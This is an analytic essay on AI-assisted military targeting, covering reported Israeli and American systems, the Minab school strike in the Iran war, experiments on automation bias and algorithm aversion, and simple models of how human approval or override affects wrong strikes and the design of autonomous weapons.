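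The evidence that the army uses these tools is stronger than the evidence for the 20-second checks. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy reportedly does. The Unit 8200 lecture is very hard to reconcile with the denial that the army uses AI to predict who is a militant. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The reports of 20-second checks rest on anonymous testimony. The IDF's answer to them mostly describes its directives, which are weak evidence of what officers did under pressure in October 2023.

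In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue from reported Israeli practice that such software is no longer a mere aid, because it increasingly helps to identify, select and nominate targets. That seems fair if the officers' account is even roughly accurate. A person still approved each strike on a junior suspect, but Lavender and its threshold had largely determined who would die.

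### Maven and the war with Iran

The main American system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, has a broader use. It combines more than 150 kinds of data and lets staff plan strikes in a single program. Reed Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, compares using it to ordering a takeaway, in that the user clicks and drags and the system suggests what to hit. The system can also help rank targets and recommend munitions. Large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents for it.

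The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Michael Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that senior American officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. During planning, Maven suggested targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Two people familiar with Maven's use told the newspaper that pairing it with Claude had sped up the campaign.

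American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 5,500 by 11 March. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Under American procedure, analysts and lawyers vet each target, and a three-star commander usually signs off. Software can assemble a list in minutes, but it does not shorten the work of checking whether each building is still what it is labeled as. Three people who know the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets might not have been rechecked, given the speed and scale of the operation.

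### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Many commentators immediately suspected that AI was involved.

The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard. By about 2017 it had its own walls, entrances and play area, all visible in satellite images, but the American targeting database still listed it as a military site. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry told its reporters that the site went into Maven under its old label, along with other potential targets, and came out as a recommended target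 for the first day. They also said that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on Maven's AI and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, blame people. They say the compound was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, and that analysts missed changes in the satellite pictures and public information about the school. A former senior defence official also warned The Washington Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved.

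CNN's sources said, in a story carried by KEYT, that senior officers bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's story, places the warnings inside the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

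These accounts are compatible. People created the false label years before the war. If the officials are right, Maven then carried the label into a list of recommendations, and some of its users trusted it to do a check that it did not do. But nobody has established that the software caused the strike. There is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned, that a language model helped to select the school, or that the school would not have been struck if staff had drawn up the list by hand.

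Two different failures seem to have occurred, and they call for different remedies. In 2019 an analyst recorded the changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main database. Even without AI, this resembles Talbert's triage trap, because a recorded doubt never reached the people who could act on it. Senior officers did receive the warnings about old intelligence, but went ahead anyway. Better software might have delivered the analyst's note, but it could not have made hurried officers heed the warnings.

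Nobody was assigned to look for the school, either. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site. UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

The Pentagon has not released its findings on the Iran school strike. Officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item drawing on The Atlantic, still described the reasons for the strike as undisclosed.

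### The benefits that supporters claim

Supporters of these systems claim that software can search more widely than people, estimate civilian harm better, and keep consistent records.

The argument that wider searches find targets faster is easy to accept. In December 2023 the Israeli military said that Gospel had helped it identify fighters and equipment rapidly while reducing civilian casualties. In OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), critics said this claim was unproven at best. By that December, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza.

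Software that finds targets could greatly increase destruction even if every target is lawful. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Yahli Shereshevsky (2026) notes that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find them all. He imagines human analysts who find 100 targets in a year and software that finds 50 in a day. He and Yuval Shany suggest a stricter rule for strikes on targets found by software, such as a presumption that a strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit. Shereshevsky admits that nobody knows whether armies that hate each other would destroy much less without the software.

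Software could in principle improve estimates of civilian harm, since it can combine maps, population figures and the blast effects of a given bomb faster than a person can. The Israeli military used a tool of this kind to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. It divided the territory into 620 blocks and coloured each by how many of its residents had left, using location data from more than a million phones. Human Rights Watch pointed out that phone masts give only a rough position and that most of Gaza had lost its electricity. A family whose phone is dead isn't counted, so the block looks emptier, and safer to bomb, than it is. Data that the army apparently published by mistake also contained population figures that matched a ten-year-old census.

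The more promising use is to search for reasons *not* to attack. Albergotti notes that computer vision can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, and that a simple internet search could have revealed the Minab school. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might rule it out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This kind of software adds information to the reviewer's screen instead of removing it, and its false alarms cause delays rather than deaths, at least when the strike isn't urgent.

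A program can apply one standard to every case. One of the officers Abraham interviewed valued this consistency because he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A program can also log which data it used, what threshold it applied, who approved the target and how long they took. But the log is useful only if it also records the reasons for a nomination, and Human Rights Watch warns that machine-learning systems often cannot supply them. An investigator could learn that a dead man scored 87 out of 100 and that an officer approved the strike after 20 seconds, without learning why the program classified him as a fighter.

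## Whether people catch the software's mistakes before approving

### How much a reviewer can help

A reviewer can go wrong in two ways, by approving a wrong nomination or by rejecting a right one. A small model shows how the two combine. Let *p* be the share of nominations that are wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer rejects a wrong one, and *r* the chance that the reviewer rejects a right one. The wrong share of approved strikes is then:

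p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − r))

Suppose 10% of 1,000 nominations are wrong (p = 0.10), the error rate Israeli officers reportedly found when they sampled Lavender's list. If the reviewer catches half of the wrong nominations (d = 0.5) and also rejects a tenth of the right ones (r = 0.1), then 50 of the 100 wrong nominations and 810 of the 900 right ones get through. The army carries out 860 strikes, of which 50, or about 5.8%, are wrong.

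If a coin toss replaces the reviewer, d and r are both 0.5. The army then carries out 500 strikes, of which 50 are wrong, which is 10% again. The coin toss prevents 50 mistaken attacks, but only by halving the number of attacks, which a commander could do without a reviewer. Whenever d equals r, review doesn't change the share of strikes that are wrong.

A more suspicious reviewer is not necessarily better. Review multiplies the ratio of wrong strikes to right ones by (1 − d)/(1 − r), which is about 0.56 in the first example. A reviewer who rejects 60% of the wrong nominations (d) and 28% of the right ones (r) also gets 0.56, so the share of approved strikes that are wrong is still 5.8%. They approve fewer wrong strikes, 40 instead of 50, but reject nearly three times as many right ones.

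The model treats d as one number, but it is an average over different kinds of mistakes. A reviewer might nearly always recognize a hay baler in a clear drone video, but almost never catch that a target is a school if the screen shows only a database entry listing it as a barracks.

Better software can also lower d. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose an improvement in the software halves p to 0.05, and the reviewer relaxes and now rejects only 20% of the wrong nominations and 5% of the right ones. The wrong share of strikes falls to 4.2%, but it would have been only 5% without the reviewer.

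### People who follow bad advice

Most experiments study d and r indirectly, by giving people advice and counting how often they change their answers. The usual starting point is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and judged whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds a supposed team member then offered an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could switch. The survey described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

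People switched answers in 23% of the rounds when they could. Human advisers persuaded them more often than algorithms did when both were well tested, but less often when both were half-tested. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect even an unfinished algorithm to be better than an analyst still in training.

Their main result is that the predicted chance of switching after AI advice varied with people's background in AI. It was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as algorithm aversion (the tendency to distrust a machine's advice more than equally good human advice) among people with the least background, automation bias among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know the most. The switching rates alone don't establish this, because a switch counts the same whether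 the advice was right or wrong. The 16% could mean that knowledgeable people resist bad advice or that they ignore good advice. The sample also included few real experts, as only 25 of about 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI completely correctly.

In a follow-up that separated good advice from bad, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. In a model that covered only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the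 comparison group.

The cadets also took testing into account, as they should have. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but whether it was described as a human or a machine made no significant difference. Neither description significantly affected how often the young civilians switched.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the gap, but they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing between two options. People who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the cadets also answered three years after the public, when AI was far more familiar, and the public sample came from nine countries. Horowitz told Defense One that the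 cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

The study also reports that both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is hard to use because it seems to include people who already had the right answer. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number of easy rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 is about 524). Similarly, a cadet who started with a wrong answer and then received AI advice that matched it does not count as misled. The comparison between the two groups is still informative, but these results don't give values for d or r.

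*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming results. In its experiments, 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online took part in a mock drone operation. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants had to identify it from memory, listen to a robot's opinion, answer again, and decide whether to fire a missile. The instructions warned them that mistakes could cause children to suffer and die. The robot said it could be wrong, but participants did not know that its opinions were random.

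When the robot disagreed with them, people reversed their judgement in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. In the laboratory, 72.1% of first answers were right, but only 53.8% of final answers were right when the robot had disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than random guessing. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed their judgement 67.9% of the time for a humanoid that talked and gestured, and 65.1% of the time for a plain machine that displayed its verdict as text.

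The participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They had only a faint memory to go on, and they rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100. Those who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had been more confident (about 66) than those who changed them (about 50). Participants got no feedback on their accuracy, so they couldn't discover that the robot was guessing. The experiments show that people trusted a bad adviser too much, but without a human adviser for comparison, they don't show that people trusted it because it was a machine. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military target identification.

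### People who resist or ignore the software

The largest of these experiments on military personnel suggests the opposite. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in the security writer Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the method as an experimental survey in which personnel assess target intelligence from either AI or human analysts.

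Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. Shereshevsky reports that this was especially true when the expected harm to civilians was high, and that he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. The gap disappeared when they gave participants more detailed information. According to the abstract, explanations led participants to evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully.

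This is much better evidence of algorithm aversion than the West Point figure, because it compares advice from a machine with advice from people. But the headline result measures how readily soldiers approve strikes, not whether they approve the right ones. General distrust of software raises both d and r, and the wrong share of strikes falls only if the reviewer becomes pickier about the wrong nominations than about the right ones. Soldiers could also prefer human intelligence and still rubber-stamp. If they approved 95% of the officers' targets and 90% of the software's, they would show algorithm aversion but might not have checked either set properly.

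If soldiers approve more of the software's targets when they can see detailed reasons for them, that is an improvement only if the extra targets are good ones. Kahn and colleagues point to research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

In an Australian experiment, software-style labels made no measurable difference in either direction to trainee officers' decisions to shoot. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked the trainees to protect a patrol with a remotely controlled gun. The trainees watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a person appeared and produced either a weapon or something harmless, such as a phone or a camera. They had to decide whether to shoot. Some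 clips had a correct label like those produced by image-recognition software, some had an incorrect one, and some had none. The experiment tested the effect of labels and not strictly human approval, since the trainees chose the target themselves.

In one set of results from the first round, the 54 trainees decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 75.9% with incorrect labels and 78.2% with no labels. The researchers suspected the footage was too clear for labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred it for a second round with 27 new trainees. The labels still had no significant effect, but with so few people, the second round could easily have missed an effect of ten percentage points.

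The trainees ignored the software but still made dangerous mistakes. One harmless object was an unusually shaped camera. For a person in military clothing in the clearer footage, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when he held a rifle and 32% when he held the camera, which means most trainees would have shot the man with the camera. A correct label from the software could have told them what they were looking at, but it did not detectably help. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also found that trainees remained very confident when they were wrong. Many said they stopped trusting the software after seeing it make one mistake.

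People may resist a machine more when it gives moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants often questioned whether the robot understood morality at all, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No one advised by the robot described following it blindly. But these are people's own accounts of their reasoning, and Holbrook's participants might have given similar accounts even though they usually deferred to the robot when it disagreed with them.

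### Why the results conflict

| Study | People | Task | Human adviser for comparison? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Identify aircraft | Yes | Switching peaked among people who knew a little about AI |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Identify aircraft | Yes | Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often |
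| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 civilians | Recall whether a target was hostile, then decide whether to kill | No | Most people gave way to a robot that was guessing |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve or reject strikes | Yes | People approved less readily when the information came from software |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire | No | Labels had no significant effect |

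These findings conflict less than they appear to. The Israeli study tested whether people trust software less than they trust a human, while Holbrook's experiments tested whether people defer to a machine when they have no other help. The same reviewer could trust an intelligence officer over the software but still defer to the software when alone and unsure.

How often people defer to the software probably depends most on the quality of their own evidence. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of an image, and most of them deferred. The cadets could compare a picture with a guide, and they seldom deferred. The Australian trainees watched 20 seconds of video, and the labels had little effect on them. Similar differences appear within single studies. In the nine-country survey, participants switched about three percentage points more often in harder rounds. In Australia, more trainees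 said that the labels had affected them when the footage was blurred. If this is right, a reviewer who sees only a name and a score is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants, whatever their rank or training, because they have no evidence of their own to check the software against.

Training may well help too, but only the West Point study gave military and civilian participants the same task, and it could not separate the effect of training from other differences between the two groups.

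The effect of time pressure is harder to assess. In the nine-country survey, the harder rounds were shorter and also showed less of the aircraft, so nobody can tell which change affected the results. Holbrook's participants could think for as long as they liked, and most still gave way, so people can defer too much without being rushed. Some of the Australian trainees complained that the clips dragged and didn't feel urgent, which the researchers think may have made the labels less useful to them.

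High stakes do not reliably make people sceptical of machines. Israeli participants were especially wary of the software when many civilians might die, but Holbrook's participants deferred to the machine even just after reading about dying children. They were less willing to reverse a judgement that the target was civilian than one that it was hostile. High stakes may make people more reluctant to kill, whoever recommends it, without making them better at spotting a machine's mistakes.

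The experiments probably make people look more careful than they would be at work. In both aircraft studies and in Holbrook's, people committed to an answer before they received the machine's, whereas a reviewer of nominations usually sees the software's answer first. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive AI advice, to reduce overtrust. Their own design already included something like this, and most people still deferred to the machine.

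Second, the advice in these experiments was wrong about half the time. The Australian trainees could see a gun where the label described something harmless, and they concluded that the software was unreliable. A reviewer whose software is wrong once in ten nominations, and who may never learn which one, gets no such warning. The Australian researchers recommend repeating the experiment with software that is right 80% of the time. A test with a dozen clips is also too short to show much about how alert a reviewer would be after 400 nominations in a week.

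All of these experiments also leave out errors of *omission*, in which someone fails to act because the software raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues note that they could measure only errors of *commission*, in which someone acts on bad advice. A reviewer who approves a strike because nothing on the screen indicated a school has made an error of omission.

### Surveys and wars

One fair criticism of this research is that people answering a survey have no commander waiting for an answer and no infantry under fire. RUSI suggests three likely causes for the hurried reviews reported in Gaza: automation bias, pressure to create and approve large numbers of targets, and tired analysts. Experiments on individuals address only automation bias. War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence publication, carried a similar argument that time limits can reduce approval to a procedural act and that institutional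 pressures matter more than any particular system. The worry has grown since the war with Iran. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Shereshevsky replies that legal and ethical scholars have often assumed automation bias in targeting without any evidence of it. He argues that they have also tended to overlook the research on algorithm aversion, and have repeated the assumption so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom. He describes his own result as a single study with clear limits, and wants more research on the conditions that lead people toward automation bias or algorithm aversion.

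Both sides have a point because they are addressing different questions. The experiments count against the idea that soldiers naturally believe whatever a computer reports. They are much weaker evidence about whether reviewers in a particular army check their targets, since reviewers without any automation bias may still approve targets unchecked if the army sets a quota or tells its officers that the list is good enough. Even a soldier who distrusts the software can follow that order. Kahn and colleagues accept that if official procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decisions and not with a biased operator.

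The Gaza dispute fits this pattern. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. Abraham's sources, who reported the 20-second checks, also said their superiors had permitted them. On both accounts, commanders made the important choice, so the officers' testimony, even if entirely true, is weak evidence that people instinctively defer to machines.

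What an army should do depends on why reviewers miss the software's mistakes. If they trust the software too much, the army can train them, show them the raw evidence and have them form a view before they see the software's conclusion. If they have a quota to meet or too little time, those measures won't help much, and commanders have to allow more minutes per target and accept that reviewers will reject more of them.

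An army could find out for itself which problem it has. To estimate d under real working conditions, at least for the kinds of mistake it thought to plant, it could slip nominations it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' queue and count how many they reject, with a safeguard to stop the planted nominations before they reach a crew. To estimate r, a second team with plenty of time could re-examine a random sample of all the nominations and count how many of the sound ones the first reviewers had rejected. Reviewers who knew that some nominations were planted would also have a reason to check each one properly.

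## How a weapon fires unless a person stops it

A supervisor often has only seconds to spot a mistake and stop the weapon from firing, whereas a reviewer can take as long over a nomination as commanders allow. Most experience of this kind of supervision comes from air defence. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites an estimate that 89 countries operate air defence systems, which generally have a manual and an automatic mode.

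Three American systems are the usual examples. Aegis links the radars, computers and weapons of US Navy cruisers and destroyers. According to NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the navy's ships, its automation reduces dependence on operators and allows almost instant decisions. Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun for missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets by itself, then check whether it has destroyed them. Patriot fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Hawley, who has more than 35 years' experience with Patriot, mostly as an engineering psychologist, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode a person must approve firing, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person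 overrides it.

### From activation to release

The crew of a frigate escorting tankers past a hostile coast would decide what the weapon may shoot at and where before switching it to automatic. They might let it engage objects within 10 kilometres that fly low towards the ship at more than 800 kilometres an hour, and bar it from firing into the sector where their own helicopter is working. A radar can measure all of this, but it cannot detect whether an approaching pilot is lost.

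An officer then activates the automatic mode, and the weapon can fire without further human action. This can make official assurances about "authorising" such weapons hard to interpret. In 2014 Lord Astor told Parliament that a human has to authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. Authorisation here could mean approving each burst or only switching on the automatic mode.

The radar detects an object and works out its speed and path. Software then classifies it. In the sequence Bode and Watts describe, the system compares the object's path with approved engagement zones, which people draw up from the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. Some systems also send a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter can't answer, so silence does not prove that an aircraft is hostile. If several objects qualify as threats,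 the computer ranks them.

The weapon then alerts the supervisor to the target it is about to engage, usually with a symbol on a screen. If the symbol just reads "missile", the supervisor has little basis for questioning the identification. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest colouring incoming objects by how closely they resemble known projectiles, so that an operator can quickly see how uncertain the identification is. Their suggestion is for defences that must react in a split second, and they concede that some of these may be too fast for a person to follow at all.

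The override window is now open, and when it closes depends on the weapon. A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, so the window extends past the launch. A gun crew can cut a burst short but can't recall bullets already fired. Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft, so stopping it two seconds late lets it fire another 150 rounds. If nobody intervenes, the weapon fires, checks whether it has destroyed the object, and fires again or moves on to the next one.

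A supervisor may also have only crude ways to intervene. According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all-or-nothing, and operators can influence how it handles an engagement at only a few points. One of the contractor's engineers told him that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Accepting a high risk of mistakes made sense for a system meant for nuclear war, but Patriot works lower down, in more crowded air, where objects are much easier to misidentify. In its guidance, the army at first told units not to use the automatic mode.

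### Eleven seconds against twelve

A supervisor can stop an engagement only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit the order < override window

Suppose the window is 12 seconds. The supervisor takes 3 seconds to notice the alert, 5 to understand what the object is and 2 to decide, and the stop order takes 1 second to reach the weapon. The order arrives after 11 seconds, one second before the window closes.

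But people's response times vary. If they average 11 seconds and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the order arrives too late about 31% of the time. The real figure could well be higher in the cases that matter, when the software has misclassified an object. Such an object is likely to look odd or contradictory, so a supervisor needs longer to understand it than to recognise an ordinary missile.

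If a second object appears at the same moment, the supervisor notices both after 3 seconds, and understands and decides about the first by second 10. Doing the same for the other takes until second 17, so the order about it arrives at second 18, six seconds late. To deal with both in time, the supervisor would have to understand and decide about each in 4 seconds instead of 7.

If the weapon has a single control that stops all firing, the supervisor can press it without having understood the second object. This protects an airliner but leaves the ship undefended if the other object is a missile, so a crew under attack will be reluctant to use the control.

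Real systems can be faster than the invented one. Bode and Watts collected published response times, measured from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. The reported time is around six seconds for several short-range systems, including the Dutch-made Goalkeeper and Russia's Pantsir-S1, and 9 to 10 seconds for Russia's longer-range S-400. The software uses part of that time to classify the object, so a supervisor has even less before the weapon fires. Other radars in the network may give earlier warning, and a crew does not have to run a system at its fastest. Still, someone who needs 11 seconds cannot stop an engagement that takes six, and better training is unlikely to make up the whole difference.

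### More engagements than one person can examine

A supervisor who could handle any one engagement may still fail to keep up with a stream of them. If an engagement arrives every 20 seconds and each takes 30 seconds to examine, the supervisor can examine at most 120 of the 180 that arrive in an hour. The other 60 go ahead without anyone having examined them properly.

The supervisor can handle at most two thirds of cases, and only if some can wait until the supervisor is free. Suppose instead that the window is barely longer than 30 seconds, so nothing can wait, and that engagements arrive at random, still averaging one every 20 seconds. After finishing a case, the supervisor waits 20 seconds on average for the next and then spends 30 seconds on it. They therefore handle one case every 50 seconds. An average of 2.5 arrive in that time, so the supervisor handles only 40% of them, because they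 are idle during lulls and miss cases that arrive while they are busy.

More supervisors help, but each adds less than the one before. On the same assumptions, two people who split the work perfectly would examine about 69% of the engagements, and three would examine about 87%. Real attackers also won't space out their missiles to give supervisors time. The S-400 can reportedly engage 36 targets at once, and one person spending 30 seconds on each would need 18 minutes.

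Hawley, who is generally sceptical of automatic operation, accepts it for attacks of this kind. A large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm people who approve each shot, as well as supervisors who trust the system too little to let it work. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues much more broadly that human supervision "collapses under realistic operational conditions" because of automation bias, the short time to intervene and the speed of machines. The arithmetic supports this for large, fast attacks, but not for a weapon that engages a target once an hour and gives its supervisor two minutes' notice.

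### The same person under both arrangements

We can also use the earlier reviewer model to compare approval with override. As before, *p* is the share of targets that are wrong, *d* is the chance that the person rejects a wrong target, and *r* is the chance that the person rejects a right one. We add *q*, the chance that the person reaches a case in time.

In 100 cases with p = 0.10, d = 0.5, r = 0.1 and q = 0.4, there are 10 wrong targets and 90 right ones. The person reaches 40 of them, 4 wrong and 36 right, and rejects 2 of the wrong ones and 3.6 of the right ones. Under approval, the weapon strikes only the targets that the person has reached and accepted, so it strikes 2 wrong targets and 32.4 right ones. Under override, it strikes every target that the person has not rejected, so it strikes 8 wrong targets and 86.4 right ones.

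In symbols, as shares of all cases:

- **approval:** pq(1 − d) wrong strikes and (1 − p)q(1 − r) right ones;
- **override:** p(1 − qd) wrong strikes and (1 − p)(1 − qr) right ones.

Here are the results per 100 cases for other values of q, with the rest unchanged:

| Chance of reaching a case (q) | Approval: wrong strikes | Approval: right strikes | Override: wrong strikes | Override: right strikes |
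|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 32.4 | 8 | 86.4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 64.8 | 6 | 82.8 |
| 1 | 5 | 81 | 5 | 81 |

If the person reviews every case, approval and override give the same result. If the person reviews none, the weapon never fires under approval and fires unsupervised under override. Adding staff therefore reduces wrong strikes under override but increases them under approval, because more attacks go ahead, including mistaken ones.

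At q = 0.4, override produces 54 more right strikes and 6 more wrong ones, all from the 60 cases that nobody reached. Override does better if one wrong strike does less harm than nine missed threats, since 54 divided by 6 is 9. That threshold is (1 − p)/p, so it depends only on how often the software is wrong. If 1% of its targets are wrong, the threshold is 99 missed threats for each wrong strike. If 30% are wrong, it is about 2.3. The value of q affects how much the two arrangements differ in total harm, but not which one is better.

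For the frigate, override is clearly the better choice, because firing a burst at a false radar echo over empty sea only wastes ammunition, which is far less harmful than failing to stop a real missile. The waste still matters, since Phalanx's magazine holds 1,550 rounds, about 21 seconds of fire. If the false target could be an airliner, a wrong shot could do far more harm.

The comparison shifts towards approval for the launchers hidden in farmland. A wrong strike may kill a farmer's family, while a missed launcher may shell a town. But the army may also find the launcher again ten minutes later, in which case the miss only delayed the strike. The table makes approval look worse than it is when unexamined cases can wait.

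The model assumes that the same person catches mistakes equally well under both arrangements. This makes override look better than it is, because a supervisor racing a deadline probably catches fewer. If d falls to 0.2 under override and stays at 0.5 under approval, override produces 9.2 wrong strikes instead of 8, and the threshold falls from nine missed threats to 7.5. The model can also make approval look better than it is, if a reviewer under pressure starts accepting cases without looking at them. Bode and Watts argue that, at machine speed, a requirement for approval can in practice become only a brief chance to veto.

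The threshold is also not a legal test, because the law of war does not let an army offset a strike on civilians against the missiles it shot down elsewhere. The calculation helps to compare arrangements before a war, when nobody knows which of the software's targets will be wrong.

Officials make similar comparisons without calculating the risks. A Pentagon memo on defences against drones, signed in September 2026, tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using them. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo is meant to get equipment to units faster and does not change the rules for operating it.

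### When the link fails

A supervisor on a ship may sit a few decks from the gun, but a drone's supervisor may be hundreds of kilometres away. A stop order then has to travel over a link that weather, terrain or the enemy can break. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the Pentagon's current directive on autonomy still lists degraded communications, jamming, spoofing (false signals) and decoys among the possible causes of failure.

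What the weapon does next depends on how people designed and programmed it. Suppose that the link to a drone hunting for rocket launchers goes dead halfway through its two hours. The designers had roughly four options:

- **Stop.** The drone attacks nothing until the link returns. This is the safest choice for the farmers below, but an enemy with a jammer can now switch the weapon off.
- **Return.** It flies home. A missile in flight cannot do that, although it might be able to destroy itself or steer for empty ground.
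- **Continue.** It carries on hunting. Jamming no longer protects the launchers, but the weapon has become one that nobody can stop.
- **Finish only what it has begun.** It completes the current engagement and starts no others.

The last option may be a sensible compromise, depending on how the designers define "begun". If the link fails 4 seconds into a 12-second window, the weapon has selected its target, but the supervisor has not had a fair chance to object. To protect the supervisor's role, the designers would have to count an engagement as begun only after the window has closed.

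The weapon also has to detect that it has lost the link. Often the control station sends a regular signal, and the weapon treats a long enough silence as a failure. If the weapon waits 15 seconds and the override window is 12 seconds, it can fire while the supervisor is sending stop orders that don't arrive. The wait therefore has to be shorter than the window. If it is very short, though, every brief dropout will interrupt the mission, which will tempt commanders to choose "continue".

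Requiring approval is safer than relying on a person to override when communication fails, because without an answer the weapon attacks no new target. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive, which the Pentagon replaced in 2023, made this a design rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If such a weapon lost its link, it was not to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. It could still attack a target selected earlier, even if a bus had since pulled up beside that target.

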